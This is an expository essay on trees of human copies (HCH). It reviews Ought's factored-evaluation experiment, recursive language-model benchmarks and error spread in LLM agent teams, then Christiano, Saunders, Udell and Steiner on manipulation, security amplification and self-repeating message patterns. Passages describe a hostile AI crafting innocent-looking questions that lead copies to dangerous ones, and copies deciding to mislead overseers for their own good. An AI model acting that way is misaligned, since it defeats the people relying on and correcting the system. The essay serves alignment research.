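Each case came in three versions, and no judge read the review in any of them. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 characters of rebuttal. At depth 2, the claim rested on several subclaims, each with its own quotes. Some judges saw one subclaim and its quotes, while others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was if all the subclaims were true.

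At least four people rated every step from 0 to 100 percent. Ought called a step valid if a chosen percentile of its ratings was above a threshold. The tree accepted a claim only if every step was valid. The analysis covered 2,722 ratings and 49 reviews, 24 of true claims and 25 of false ones.

| Depth | Steps per tree | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
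| 0 | 1 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 4.2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

(The counts in the first two rows include two extra reviews.)

Depth 0 was no better than chance. The median rating was 50 percent for both true and false claims, and when participants had to guess, they got 20 of 51 claims right. The table shows 55 percent because Ought chose the percentile and threshold separately for each depth after seeing the data. The figures for depths 1 and 2 are probably too high for the same reason, but both beat depth 0 across a range of settings.

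The results depend heavily on those settings. Ought lists three others for depth 2, which give accuracies of 67, 59 and 55 percent. The setting that gave 69 percent used almost the lowest rating each step received. A tree had about 32 ratings on average, and under this setting any one of them could get an argument rejected if it fell below about 23 percent.

We can learn little about trees of copies from the improvement over depth 0. Judges at depth 0 had no access to the review, so the gain at depth 1 shows that evidence helps but doesn't show that consulting others does. A depth-1 argument has only one step, which a person can judge alone, so in Hugh's terms it is a tree of depth zero. Only the depth-2 arguments resemble a root with helpers (about three). The relevant comparison is therefore between 65 and 69 percent, and Ought says its results don't show whether those two depths differ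 significantly. The judges of the main claim at depth 2 could also read up to 600 characters instead of 400, which should have given that depth an advantage.

The participants also had an easier job than Hugh's copies. An expert who knew the whole review had already divided the argument for them. Judges of the main claim assumed that the subclaims were true, so a colleague's mistake about a subclaim could not mislead them. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether people can spot a bad step while seeing little of the rest of the argument.

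Short quotes often couldn't show that a claim was false. For example, one false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. Other parts of the review made this clear, for instance by mentioning that one of them was a college graduate, but that evidence was hard to fit into a short quote. More time would not have helped the judges here, because the message limit kept them from seeing the evidence.

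In another case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. One subclaim said the reviewer was excited that the film was spreading, but the reviewer was actually excited about its artistic take on history. Judges overlooked the missing evidence, and the second expert couldn't point it out because no quote from the review shows that something is missing. Ought examined nine false claims that the method had accepted, and eight involved missing evidence that judges had overlooked. So Hugh's checking rate may be much lower for omissions than for false statements.

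Ought lists several other limitations. Its own employees, who knew the purpose of the experiment, wrote the claims and the arguments, and chose claims that suited depth-2 trees. The claims stayed close to the text, so the results may not apply to harder inferences. The instructions changed slightly during the experiment, and some participants rated several steps of the same tree. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, perhaps because the task was unclear. The experiment stopped at depth 2, but Ought expected deeper trees to do better and hoped that a depth-5 tree could reliably judge many more claims.

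### Language models that call themselves

Deeper trees are much easier to build out of language models. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) place a long text in a programming session instead of giving it to the model directly. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, and the code can call other models, or helpers, on those parts. At depth 0, the model can write code but has no helpers. At depth 1, its helpers are ordinary models that cannot call others. At depths 2 and 3, the helpers have their own programming sessions and can call further helpers. Each helper can read about 500,000 characters.

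They tried this on four tasks. In the first, the model answers questions about a collection of computer code. In the second, it answers research questions using information scattered over 1,000 documents. In the third, called OOLONG, it must sort nearly every entry in a long list into categories and combine the results. The fourth uses similar lists, but the answer depends on pairs of entries. The table gives scores out of 100 for two models. GPT-5 used a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, for its helpers, while Qwen3-Coder called copies of itself.

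| Model and task | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, code | 58 | 62 | 66 | 58 |
| GPT-5, research | 88 | 91.3 | 92 | 92 |
| GPT-5, list | 36 | 56 | 56.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5, pairs | 43.9 | 58 | 65.5 | 76 |
| **GPT-5, average** | 56 | 67 | 70 | 71 |
| Qwen3-Coder, code | 66 | 56 | 54 | 44 |
| Qwen3-Coder, research | 46 | 44.7 | 68 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, list | 43.5 | 48 | 26 | 32 |
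| Qwen3-Coder, pairs | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19 | 21.1 |
| **Qwen3-Coder, average** | 43 | 43 | 42 | 41 |

GPT-5 gained most from its first level of helpers, and later levels helped mainly on the task with pairs. Qwen3-Coder did slightly worse on average as its trees got deeper. Zhang and colleagues say this is because it often writes faulty code, and at greater depths its helpers do too. This fits the earlier arithmetic, where the error rate determines how many levels a tree can have before it does more harm than good. But faulty code doesn't explain why a second level raised Qwen3-Coder's score on the research questions from 45 to 68. The task with pairs has only 20 questions, so small differences there mean little.

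A model can stop before it reaches these maximum depths. For GPT-5 on the task with pairs, the average cost per question was 33 cents at depth 1 and 39 cents at depth 3, so the model can't have been filling every level with helpers. In cousin_it's tree, by contrast, two more levels would multiply the number of copies by a hundred.

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of the experiment with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and got worse results at depth 2. On OOLONG, DeepSeek's score fell from 42.1 at depth 1 to 33.7 at depth 2, and Kimi's from 60 to 55. On a simple search for a phrase in a long text, both models scored 100 without recursion. With recursion, DeepSeek scored 85 at depth 1 and 70 at depth 2, and Kimi scored 90 at both depths. DeepSeek's average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds without recursion to 89 seconds at depth 1 and 345 seconds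 at depth 2.

This is weak evidence against deeper trees. Wang ran each condition once with 20 questions, so the drop from 85 to 70 is a difference of three questions. Many of the failures were also due to format. DeepSeek scored zero on OOLONG without recursion, but Wang found in an early run that it had worked out the answers and lost points for writing long explanations instead of the short form the test required. So its jump from 0 to 42.1 at depth 1 doesn't show that helpers made it reason better.

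One of DeepSeek's failures at depth 2 is more relevant to Hugh. DeepSeek had to find the "special magic numbers" in a text that contained a hidden, made-up number. It answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. It had lost track of the text and answered from general knowledge. A copy of Hugh who gets a short question without its background could easily do the same.

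How a model divides a problem can matter more than whether it has helpers. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of long reasoning problems. It solved 38.7 percent of them alone, 50.6 percent at depth 1, and 65.6 percent at depth 1 with hints about how to divide the problems. On the mathematics problems, it solved 26 percent alone, 5.6 percent with helpers but no hints, and 32 percent with both. Hugh might therefore do better to answer a question alone than to divide it badly.

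### Models trained to divide problems

Yang and colleagues trained models to make recursive calls instead of only instructing them to. One task was a logic puzzle in which the model must decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Each call settles one more value and passes on the simpler puzzle that remains. A small model trained this way correctly answered 98 percent of easy puzzles, 95 percent of medium ones and 64 percent of hard ones, though it had seen no hard puzzles in training. Guessing would give 50 percent. Much larger models without this training scored between 46 and 53 percent on the hard puzzles, but that comparison can't separate the effects of recursion and training.

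Their second test does separate them. Yang and colleagues trained three tiny models of the same size to work out who wins from positions in the board game Go, played on a 4×4 board. All three learned from the same searches by an exact solver. The first model wrote its whole search as a single text. The second also wrote a single text but could erase old work and keep summaries. The third called itself on each new position and received only "win" or "lose" in return. On positions that needed longer searches than those in training, the third model reproduced the whole search correctly 38.5 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for the second and 1 percent for the first.

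On positions like those in training, all three models named the winner at least 96 percent of the time. When Yang and colleagues also required a valid search, the single-text model's score fell from 97 to 82 percent, but the recursive model's fell only from 99 to 97. So a system can often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and checking only the answers won't reveal this.

The same paper considers recursion in which each call can hold only a limited amount of text but the total number of steps is unlimited. It proves that recursion to any fixed depth can then solve no more problems than a single line of thought that keeps summarizing its own notes. To solve more, the depth has to grow with the problem. This agrees with the earlier example of the root who forwards one set of notes through 288 helpers, since a shallow tree with enough time behaves much like one person who keeps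 good notes.

### One move at a time

In the Towers of Hanoi run described earlier, from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, each call did as little work as possible, making a single move, and no call consulted another. A program passed the puzzle from one call to the next. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and could write at most 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

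Voting on a move continued until one answer was three votes ahead. If a call is right with probability p and all wrong answers agree, the correct answer wins with probability

p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³).

At an error rate of one in a thousand, roughly what the models achieved, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the whole puzzle fails about one time in a thousand. A lead of only two votes would result in about one wrong move in the million, on average.

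The paper also calculates the cost when each call makes m moves and the voting is on the whole block. Compared with single moves, the cost grows by a factor of 1/p^(m−1), because longer blocks are less likely to be free of errors. With the same error rate, blocks of 100 moves would cost only about 10 percent more, blocks of 1,000 about 2.7 times as much, and blocks of 10,000 about 22,000 times as much. This assumes that models don't err more often per move in longer answers, which is optimistic. Still, it suggests that pieces only need to be small enough for Hugh to usually finish one without a mistake, and a copy with a day could take on much larger pieces than a copy with 15 minutes.

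Short answers were much more reliable than long ones. The error rate rose to around 10 percent for answers longer than about 700 tokens. In one example, a model misread the position, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and kept revising its reasoning until it reached the limit. The system discarded such answers and asked again. Length here was a sign of confusion about a simple step, so this result is not a reason to give Hugh little time. If Hugh spends days on a moral question, the question may just be hard, and a strict cap would discard his best work as well as his confused work.

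Humans supplied the strategy for the puzzle, so the models only had to carry it out. In a smaller trial, models also had to work out how to break the problem down. They repeatedly split multiplication problems in two, down to a fixed depth of five, and voted on each split and each answer. With enough votes, they got every product of five-digit numbers right and 95 percent of the products of six-digit numbers. This trial resembles Hugh's tree more closely, but it varied the number of votes and not the depth, so we can't tell whether five levels were better than three.

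### How errors spread in teams

Other research tracks the mistakes of language models working in teams. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of teams on six tasks, in 260 configurations. They gave each team the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member had less. Hugh would face the same tradeoff if he divided a fixed amount of thinking time among more copies.

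The result depended on the task. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide, teams with a coordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent. These teams resemble a root with helpers. On planning in a game, where each step depends on the ones before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to lower scores on tasks where a single agent already scored above 45 percent.

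Kim and colleagues also found that errors in the agents' work multiplied 17.2-fold when the agents worked separately and nobody checked it, but only 4.4-fold when a coordinator did.

Errors inside a team's messages are hard to count. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and the researchers had given one of them the wrong destination. If another agent reports the mistake, an automatic judge that looks for false statements can count that report as a new error. Such a judge would count successful checks in Hugh's tree as failures.

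Final answers are a safer measure. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted errors in six kinds of agent teams that answered questions about Wikipedia articles. When every agent that read the shared input got the same false information, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent got it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. Even teams built from the largest and most accurate model lost 21 to 33 points when the error was shared.

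These figures support the earlier worry about blind spots. If Hugh believes something false when the tree begins, every copy believes it too, which is closer to an error planted in the shared input than to a slip by one agent. An error that begins with one agent can also spread to the others. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports that teams of language models are better at filtering out independent mistakes, but often amplify errors when they keep reusing one another's text, until they all agree on something false.

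Yu and colleagues also tested whether measurements of individual agents can predict a team's vulnerability to errors. They measured how much each agent changed an error that passed through it, then combined these measurements along the path the messages took. The predictions ranked the set-ups by vulnerability fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.84, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for the best method that ignored the team's structure. Even when the ranking was good, the predicted amount of vulnerability was not always accurate. This gives some support for estimating a tree's reliability from the error and checking rates of single copies, though the resulting failure rates would be rough.

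### From language models to Hugh

Some of these findings should apply to any tree, because they don't depend on how a language model works. Errors that every node shares do more damage than errors in one place, and a bad decomposition can make the result worse than it would be with no helpers.

The effects of depth are less likely to carry over to copies of Hugh, partly because models and people make different mistakes. Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek lost many points because they wrote broken code or used the wrong format. If a copy of Hugh wrote "I think it's five" instead of "Answer: 5", the copy above would understand. So the drops at depth 2 are probably larger than those an extra level would cause for Hugh. Stronger models might also lose less, as the results for GPT-5 suggest.

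The models had an advantage in another way, because their errors rarely coincided. Before the million-move run, its designers tested the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. That is why voting worked so well, but the errors of Hugh's copies may be much more alike.

A helper in Zhang and colleagues' experiments could take in 500,000 characters, about the length of a novel, in a single call. Hugh would need five or six hours to read that much, so he could do it if given a day but not if given 15 minutes. However, every copy of Hugh shares his memories, while a language model that receives a fragment of someone's problem has only general knowledge to fill the gaps. Hugh's copies might therefore handle short questions better, at least when Hugh already knew the missing background.

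Another difference is that Yang and colleagues trained their models on tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a problem correctly. Hugh could read instructions and practise before the tree begins, but nobody has a collection of correctly divided moral questions for him to practise on.

The scoring is the hardest part of these experiments to transfer to Hugh's tree. In all of them, the researchers could say that one depth did better than another because they knew the right answers or, in Ought's case, had an expert who was at least 90 percent sure. Suppose Hugh's tree produces the answer at depth three that he should care about people in the far future as much as about his neighbours, and the answer at depth five that he shouldn't. We have no answer key to judge which is better. Hugh could read both and say which he finds more convincing, but that only helps if the longer answer hasn't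 persuaded him by means other than good reasons.

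## Manipulation and self-repeating patterns in messages

A message can change Hugh's mind without giving him a good reason. In a tree, the copy who reads it then writes to others, so the damage can spread. Christiano calls a sequence of messages an attack if it makes the reader stop behaving cooperatively, for example by convincing him to sabotage the group. A message that leaves a copy cooperative but confused can do as much harm. As with any mistake the copies share, asking more of them the same question doesn't help.

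### How a harmful message gets in

Most obviously, someone who wants a particular verdict can word the original question to get it. A reader suggested a subtler version to David Udell, who wrote a paper on such dangers in 2022 as part of a philosophy PhD. A hostile AI system could search for a question that looks innocent to the root but leads some copy further down to produce a dangerous question. Udell replied that the paper assumed a world without such adversaries.

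Udell also gives each copy a library and a powerful computer, and points out that a book picked at random is less likely to convert someone than one an adversary recommends. The computer is more worrying because it could find a threat that nobody sent. In one of Udell's examples, a copy runs a program that searches for proofs, and it returns a valid proof that many simulated versions of him will be tortured forever unless he acts in a certain way. Nobody has met a convincing argument of this kind, but Udell thinks one may well exist among all possible messages.

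A copy can also reach a dangerous idea by thinking. Christiano imagines someone who fails whenever he thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire". If the letters appear one at a time, he may guess the ending and fail before he has read it. A longer time budget makes this more likely, because Hugh thinks of more things in a day than in 15 minutes.

Copies also receive messages from each other. Their questions pass assumptions down the tree, and the answers pass any errors or manipulation back up, so an attack that one copy reads in a library book can reach the root.

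Copies might also deceive people without any attack. Udell argued that if the original person wouldn't mislead us, neither would a tree of his copies. A critic answered that the copies share the person's values but have far greater resources, and that someone with a trillion dollars may do things he would never do without it. A copy convinced that the real Hugh is about to make a terrible mistake may decide to mislead him for his own good. Filtering messages wouldn't prevent this, because the decision comes from Hugh's own values.

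### The length of an attack and the number of chances

At 240 words a minute, a copy with 15 minutes can read at most 3,600 words. With eight hours he can read about 115,000, the length of a long novel. A short time budget therefore rules out any attack that needs a whole book. Udell notes that several manifestos have led many people to abandon their old goals, and that this is much harder to do in a 280-character tweet.

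But a short budget doesn't reduce how much the whole tree reads. A tree of 1,111 copies with 15 minutes each can read about four million words, and so can 35 copies with eight hours each. If the danger is a rare short phrase, both trees are about equally likely to encounter it. Adding levels does greatly increase the total. In cousin_it's ten-level tree, copies with 15 minutes each could read four trillion words.

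In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders (2018) warns that using more copies raises the chance that one becomes corrupted, and that the corruption could easily spread. The danger depends on how contagious the corruption is. Christiano imagines feeling an irresistible urge to do harm on one day in a million. Suppose each copy of Hugh goes wrong that rarely by himself, every copy above the last level has ten helpers, and each corrupted answer corrupts its reader with probability s. The table shows the chance that the root is corrupted.

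| Depth | s = 0.05 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 530,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 6,400 |
| 9 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 980 | 88% |

This works like the spread of unnoticed mistakes, but s may be much higher for an attack than for a slip in arithmetic, because an attack is designed to persuade. Extra levels hardly matter when s is 0.05, but when s is 0.5, a deep tree is almost certain to fail even though each copy is extremely reliable. Limiting what copies read could therefore help a lot if it makes corruption less likely to spread.

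### Splitting questions into safer ones

Christiano hoped to go further and make a group of copies harder to attack than any one of them, which he called security amplification. Suppose every question has a measurable complexity, and the simplest attack on a lone Hugh has complexity k_A. If copies can split every question into simpler pieces until each piece is below k_A, then no copy reads an attack. Corrupting the tree would therefore require a more complex attack than corrupting Hugh alone. Repeating the process, with whole groups in place of single copies, should increase the required complexity again.

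This works only if no copy, including the root, reads the whole question. Christiano's method for ensuring this is called meta-execution. The root receives something like "the sentence with the list of words [x]", where [x] is a pointer. Separate copies each look at one word and answer questions about it, while others work out how the words fit together. The group could then understand a sentence about somebody not playing solitaire without any copy seeing the harmful phrase.

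To measure complexity, Christiano asks how likely he would be to come up with a question if someone told him to pick one at random. If that probability is μ(Q), the complexity of Q in bits is

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q),

so each extra bit makes a question half as likely. His way of picking is a mixture of strategies, such as typing a random string or asking about an event in his life. Half the time, he thinks of a random question and then picks one of the subquestions that would come up while answering it.

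That last strategy is why subquestions can be simpler than the questions they come from. Suppose each question leads to m subquestions, and a particular subquestion q can arise from Q₁, Q₂ and so on. Then

μ(q) > [μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …] / 2m.

So q is simpler than Q₁ if Q₁ makes up no more than 1/(2m) of the sum in brackets. Someone who sees only q then can't guess with much confidence that it came from Q₁. With 16 subquestions per question, the limit is one in 32, so q has to leave out about five bits of information about its source. In Christiano's example, "When did [a] happen?" might come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu.

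The inequality also gives a reason to want more levels. If each subquestion leaves out eight bits instead of five, complexity falls by at least three bits per level. At three bits per level, getting from 100 bits to 27 would take 25 levels. In a tree of depth nine, complexity would fall by only 27 bits, so the leaves would still receive 73-bit questions.

Christiano was sure that a better definition of complexity must exist. One weakness of this definition is that it measures how unusual a question is rather than how dangerous it is. If Hugh broke down whenever he read the words "one more", splitting questions would hardly protect him. Christiano accepted this because the method needs a person who is already reasonably secure.

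A bad but convincing argument is harder to defuse than a magic phrase, because some copy has to evaluate it. Christiano hoped that copies could do this indirectly, for example by asking whether conclusion [x] follows from [a] and [b] without reading the full text of any of them. Hugh could then look at a record of the steps that persuaded him and ask whether they should have. But some bad arguments might survive any number of levels of review. Christiano found it hard to construct a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument that keeps passing careful review should be called unreasonable. The same doubt applies to Hugh's considered judgment, because no higher authority could tell him such an argument was wrong.

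Some judgments rest on a bare intuition. Hugh may react immediately to a thought experiment about torture and be unable to explain his reaction further. An attacker could build a case that depends on that reaction, and splitting the question wouldn't help, because the intuition can't be broken into smaller parts.

Splitting a task can even create a new problem. In Christiano's example, one copy answers the question "What does the user want?" and a second works out which action is best according to that description. Both questions look harmless, but the description may be slightly wrong, and the second copy optimizes for it as though it were right. This can happen without any attack, even when both copies do what they were asked.

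### How many inputs are safe

Christiano also estimated how simple a question must be before we can trust Hugh with it. Someone who makes up a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need 50 years to get through 100 million random questions. But Christiano guessed that people trying to find attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people picking questions at random. Ten people could then do the equivalent work in between 18 days and five years.

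He would be surprised if they found anything that worked on a careful person briefed on the risks. He felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10^8 random questions (about 27 bits) would contain no attack, and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10^30 (about 100 bits). He didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear.

Saunders treats them as the number of different messages a copy might receive, and translates them into text:

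| Kind of message | 10^8 possible messages | 10^30 possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |

The allowance for typical English is larger because such text is predictable, and the figures work out at less than three bits per word. They apply only if the rules exclude unusual wording, which an attacker may well need.

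All of this rests on Christiano's intuition alone about how robust a careful person is. But if he is even roughly right, a time budget is the wrong way to limit how much a copy reads. In 15 minutes, a copy can read 3,600 words, about a hundred times the length Christiano considered unsafe. Reading 38 words takes less than ten seconds, so a time budget short enough to enforce that limit would leave Hugh no time to think. With a message limit, he could read 38 words and then think about them all day.

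The limit has to cover the answers a copy receives as well as the question. If the question and ten replies are ten words each, Hugh reads 110 words, or nearly 300 bits. Ten yes-or-no replies would add only ten bits, but to stay within 27 bits, his question would have to be one of about 130,000 possible questions.

### What a narrow copy loses

A lookup table could replace a copy who can receive only 10^8 different messages. Someone could make the table by showing Hugh each message in advance and writing down his answer. At 15 minutes per message this would take Hugh about 12,500 working years, but the table only has to be defined, so nobody has to do this work. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a system of lookup tables could do some task should also doubt that such narrow copies could do it.

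The system loses knowledge that Hugh can use only when he sees the whole task, such as his feel for a French sentence. Saunders argues that humans first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and that a system like this then learns from that explicit reasoning rather than learning to reason directly from humans. Someone who reads a good summary of a difficult decision might choose well without a theory of how to make decisions, but narrow copies would need one.

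For a trained AI system, Christiano was willing to accept a human "who is only able to respond to the billion most common queries". He cared most about whether enough of these limited copies could still reason about anything, perhaps by consulting outside experts for the skills they had lost. He thought a successful system was about equally likely to use a small set of reasoning steps that people understand or a messy set learned from humans.

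Christiano also gave some evidence that narrow copies can do more than one might expect. In a game he played three times, two debaters disagree about what a picture shows. One says it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then defends the claim about the ears by saying that two lines meet at a 60-degree angle, and so on. If the disagreement comes down to a single pixel, the judge may look at it. Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily, and that copies could therefore recognize the picture by working up from the pixels.

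As Saunders points out, this is very different from how a person sees a cat. The difference hardly matters if Hugh wants to know what is in the picture, but if he wants to know whether he would find it beautiful, the opinions of copies who each saw a few pixels may be worthless. Questions about Hugh's values are often more like the second question, so a strict message limit could exclude what the tree is supposed to find out.

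One reader of Saunders's post thought he drew the contrast too sharply, because people already do a lot of explicit reasoning, and someone who solves a mathematics problem in steps is no less human than someone who sees the answer at once. After more thought, the reader moved towards a middle position. The pieces would have to be "absolutely tiny", and combining them might require theories that people could barely understand.

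### Later doubts about narrow messages

Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it was now clear meta-execution couldn't work on its own. Evan Hubinger, who studied which problems HCH can solve, doubted that AI systems built on such narrow messages could compete with others. He preferred filtering out strange inputs. The person he was discussing this with recalled that Christiano was still evenly split between wide and narrow messages.

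Hubinger's objection matters little if the tree is only a definition, but Saunders's point about lost knowledge still applies. Saunders became "more nervous" about the approach after he realized how much it depends on narrow messages.

Interest in the idea seems to have faded. One reader searched the forum LessWrong for "security amplification" and "meta-execution" and found a single passing mention of either term in three years. Another replied that the approach sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that it wouldn't necessarily behave well.

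Udell nevertheless included a message limit among several defences, and thought that a sentence of about six common words was very unlikely to change a thoughtful researcher's goals. Other copies could read the transcripts and remove anyone whose goals seemed to have changed, though this would roughly double the resources needed. Copies could also follow rules against running open-ended searches, and perhaps against answering questions about politics or decision theory.

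That last rule would leave much out of a definition of Hugh's considered judgment. A reader objected that moral and social progress seem inescapably political, so the tree couldn't help with them. Udell agreed, but thought this was acceptable for a system whose job was to help build a better one. But if the tree is meant to define what Hugh should want, there is no later system to answer the questions it refused.

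### Less to read, or more time to doubt

A 15-minute budget protects Hugh from long arguments but makes him a worse judge of short ones. Suppose a reply contains a 1,200-word argument for dropping the original question and working on something else. A copy with 15 minutes spends five reading it and needs most of the remaining ten for his own task, so he will probably either ignore the argument or believe it. A copy with a day has time to check the claims, ask helpers to argue the other side, and see whether he still agrees in the evening.

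An attack also doesn't have to fit into one message. Udell's critic pointed out that the first 280 characters need only persuade Hugh to ask a question whose answer continues the attack. Reading 280 characters, or about 50 words, takes around 12 seconds, so a copy with 15 minutes could read more than 70 such messages. But a copy with three helpers can receive only three more after the first, so a small branching factor is a better defence here than a short time budget.

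Christiano, Saunders and Udell all argue from intuition about what would corrupt a careful person, without measurements. Their arguments fit together better if we separate how much Hugh reads from how long he thinks. The best protection against attacks in messages would therefore be short messages, which give an attacker less room, and plenty of time to think, which gives Hugh more chance to notice that something is wrong. But Hugh can't use some of his knowledge when he sees only fragments, and he might talk himself into bad ideas during a long day alone.

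### Patterns that need no attacker

cousin_it's "universal answer", a text that brainwashes each reader into returning it, sounds like something only a malicious genius could write. Charlie Steiner, who asked whether HCH would give good advice if someone could build it, was more concerned about patterns that nobody designs.

Steiner calls a set of messages an attractor if it is small compared with all possible messages, and if a person who receives any message in the set responds with another from the same set. One example is very sad text, which leads the copy who reads it to write something very sad too. Attractors can also be good, since well-thought-out answers may encourage more of the same.

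Questions travel down the tree and answers travel up, and attractors behave differently in the two directions. Until the first reply arrives, what a copy asks depends only on the question he received, so the chain of first questions repeats the same step of turning one question into the next. The tree finishes only if this chain reaches a copy who asks nothing. A chain of sad questions can end this way, but every copy along it gets sadder questions than the topic requires.

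A copy's answer depends on both his question and the replies he receives, so almost no pattern in the replies could reproduce itself every time. Steiner therefore considers "probable attractors", patterns that are very likely to reproduce themselves at each level but may eventually die out.

Only patterns that repair themselves last. If a message strays a little from such a pattern, ordinary human reactions pull the next message back towards it. Steiner therefore thought that a sequence of flashing lights that brainwashes people into passing it on would make a terrible attractor. It would stop working if one copy got a few flashes wrong, whereas a sad letter is still sad after a bad paraphrase.

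If each copy garbles a message 30 percent of the time, a pattern that never recovers from garbling has a 4 percent chance of surviving nine levels. A pattern that recovers from nine out of ten garblings has a 76 percent chance.

Steiner expected the strongest attractors to look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human nature, and suggested several candidates. One is a way of framing a problem, which people easily adopt once someone suggests it. Another is an argument that seems important to pass on, such as a case for working on something else or an apparent solution to the whole problem. Emotional styles of writing may spread, as in the sad text. Jokes too funny not to share and seductive conspiracy theories may also spread, even among copies who had resolved to stick to the task.

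Most of these aren't bad in themselves. Steiner's objection was that a pattern lasts because of human psychology and not because it is true, so a tree full of such patterns will probably give worse answers. He also saw no reason to expect one "good reasoning" attractor that would work for every question. (Language models fall into repeating patterns too, and *models have some pretty funny attractor states* catalogues them, but Hugh's needn't be similar.)

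### Depth and the lifetime of a pattern

Whether this matters depends on how deep the tree is compared with how long its patterns last. Suppose a copy has a 2 percent chance of falling into a certain pattern when the replies he reads don't contain it, and a higher chance of continuing it when they do. The table shows the chance that the root's answer follows the pattern, treating all the replies to a copy as one message.

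| Depth | Continues half the time (lasts 2 levels on average) | Continues 95% of the time (lasts 20 levels) | Continues 99% of the time (lasts 100 levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| 9 | 3.8% | 15% | 18% |
| 30 | 3.8% | 26% | 41% |

A short-lived pattern stops becoming more common after a few levels and stays rare, so making the tree shallower does little to reduce it. A long-lived pattern builds up slowly. At depth three, a pattern that lasts 100 levels is barely more common than one that lasts 20, but by depth 30 the difference is large. A depth limit therefore helps most against the patterns that are best at repairing themselves.

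We don't know these probabilities for any real person, or how many different patterns there are. Steiner thought that if a person had an enormous number of tiny attractors, this way of describing a tree would stop being useful.

### Identical copies and short messages

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied with what she considered the strongest argument for methods that imitate people. If we could plausibly find a way to solve a problem, then a reliable imitation of us, run for long enough, should find it too. If the imitation is bound to get stuck in some strange attractor, then so are we. Hugh himself, for example, may spend decades inside a framing he picked up at school, and people still consider his judgment his own.

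Steiner agreed that an ordinary human life can be seen as a process with probable attractors, but pointed out some differences. The copies all have the same psychology, whereas people normally talk to others who find different things funny or convincing. Copies also exchange very little information compared with what a person's brain passes on to itself overnight, and each copy has to produce something that counts as an answer. Steiner expected the shared psychology to make attractors stronger, longer-lived and weirder, and thought that restrictions on messages might push copies further from normal human thinking.

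Short messages may therefore protect Hugh from attacks while making attractors worse. If a copy reads only "the evidence points to bribery", he can't see the doubts the writer left out, and he may well assume bribery in his own work. Udell also notes that with narrower messages, the tree needs more copies to do the same work. If the extra copies add levels to the tree, long-lived patterns have more chances to build up.

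Kosoy didn't think having to give an answer really constrained the copies, because they could decide what counts as an answer. The root could ask for the most useful thoughts he could come up with in a million rounds. He would pass the same request to a copy with one round fewer, study what came back, and use his remaining time to improve on it. The copy with one round left would think and write down his conclusions. If two weeks were too short to absorb the earlier work, each round could be longer. Learning from notes takes more time than remembering, and some hard-won intuitions would be lost, but she considered this overhead manageable.

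A chain nearly a million levels deep, with two weeks per copy, would amount to about 38,000 years of thought. Even a pattern that lasts 10,000 levels would have plenty of time to become established. Longer rounds would give each copy more opportunity to question what he had inherited, but he would have to want to.

Kosoy suggested using several people, perhaps the whole community of AI safety researchers, so that the copies wouldn't all have the same psychology. Steiner accepted that all these problems had fairly obvious solutions for actual imitations of people, but thought they were harder to solve in a trained approximation of HCH. A mixed group doesn't solve the problem of shared psychology if the tree is meant to define one person's considered judgment. Friends can help Hugh see past a framing, as they do in real life, but if they fill most of the tree, its answer will partly reflect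 their judgment.

### Which danger matters more

Udell compared dangerous questions to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make an AI model misclassify them. In a comment on Udell's paper, Steiner found the comparison somewhat misleading. Adversarial examples are almost impossible to get rid of, but they probably won't turn up unless a powerful adversary is looking for them. Attractors are easier to remove, because changing how the tree works may destroy them, but they can turn up without an adversary because human nature already leads people to them.

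Udell agreed, as long as the tree doesn't create its own adversaries. Udell was particularly struck by the idea of self-repair, having pictured something very like flashing lights, and texts that work the same way.

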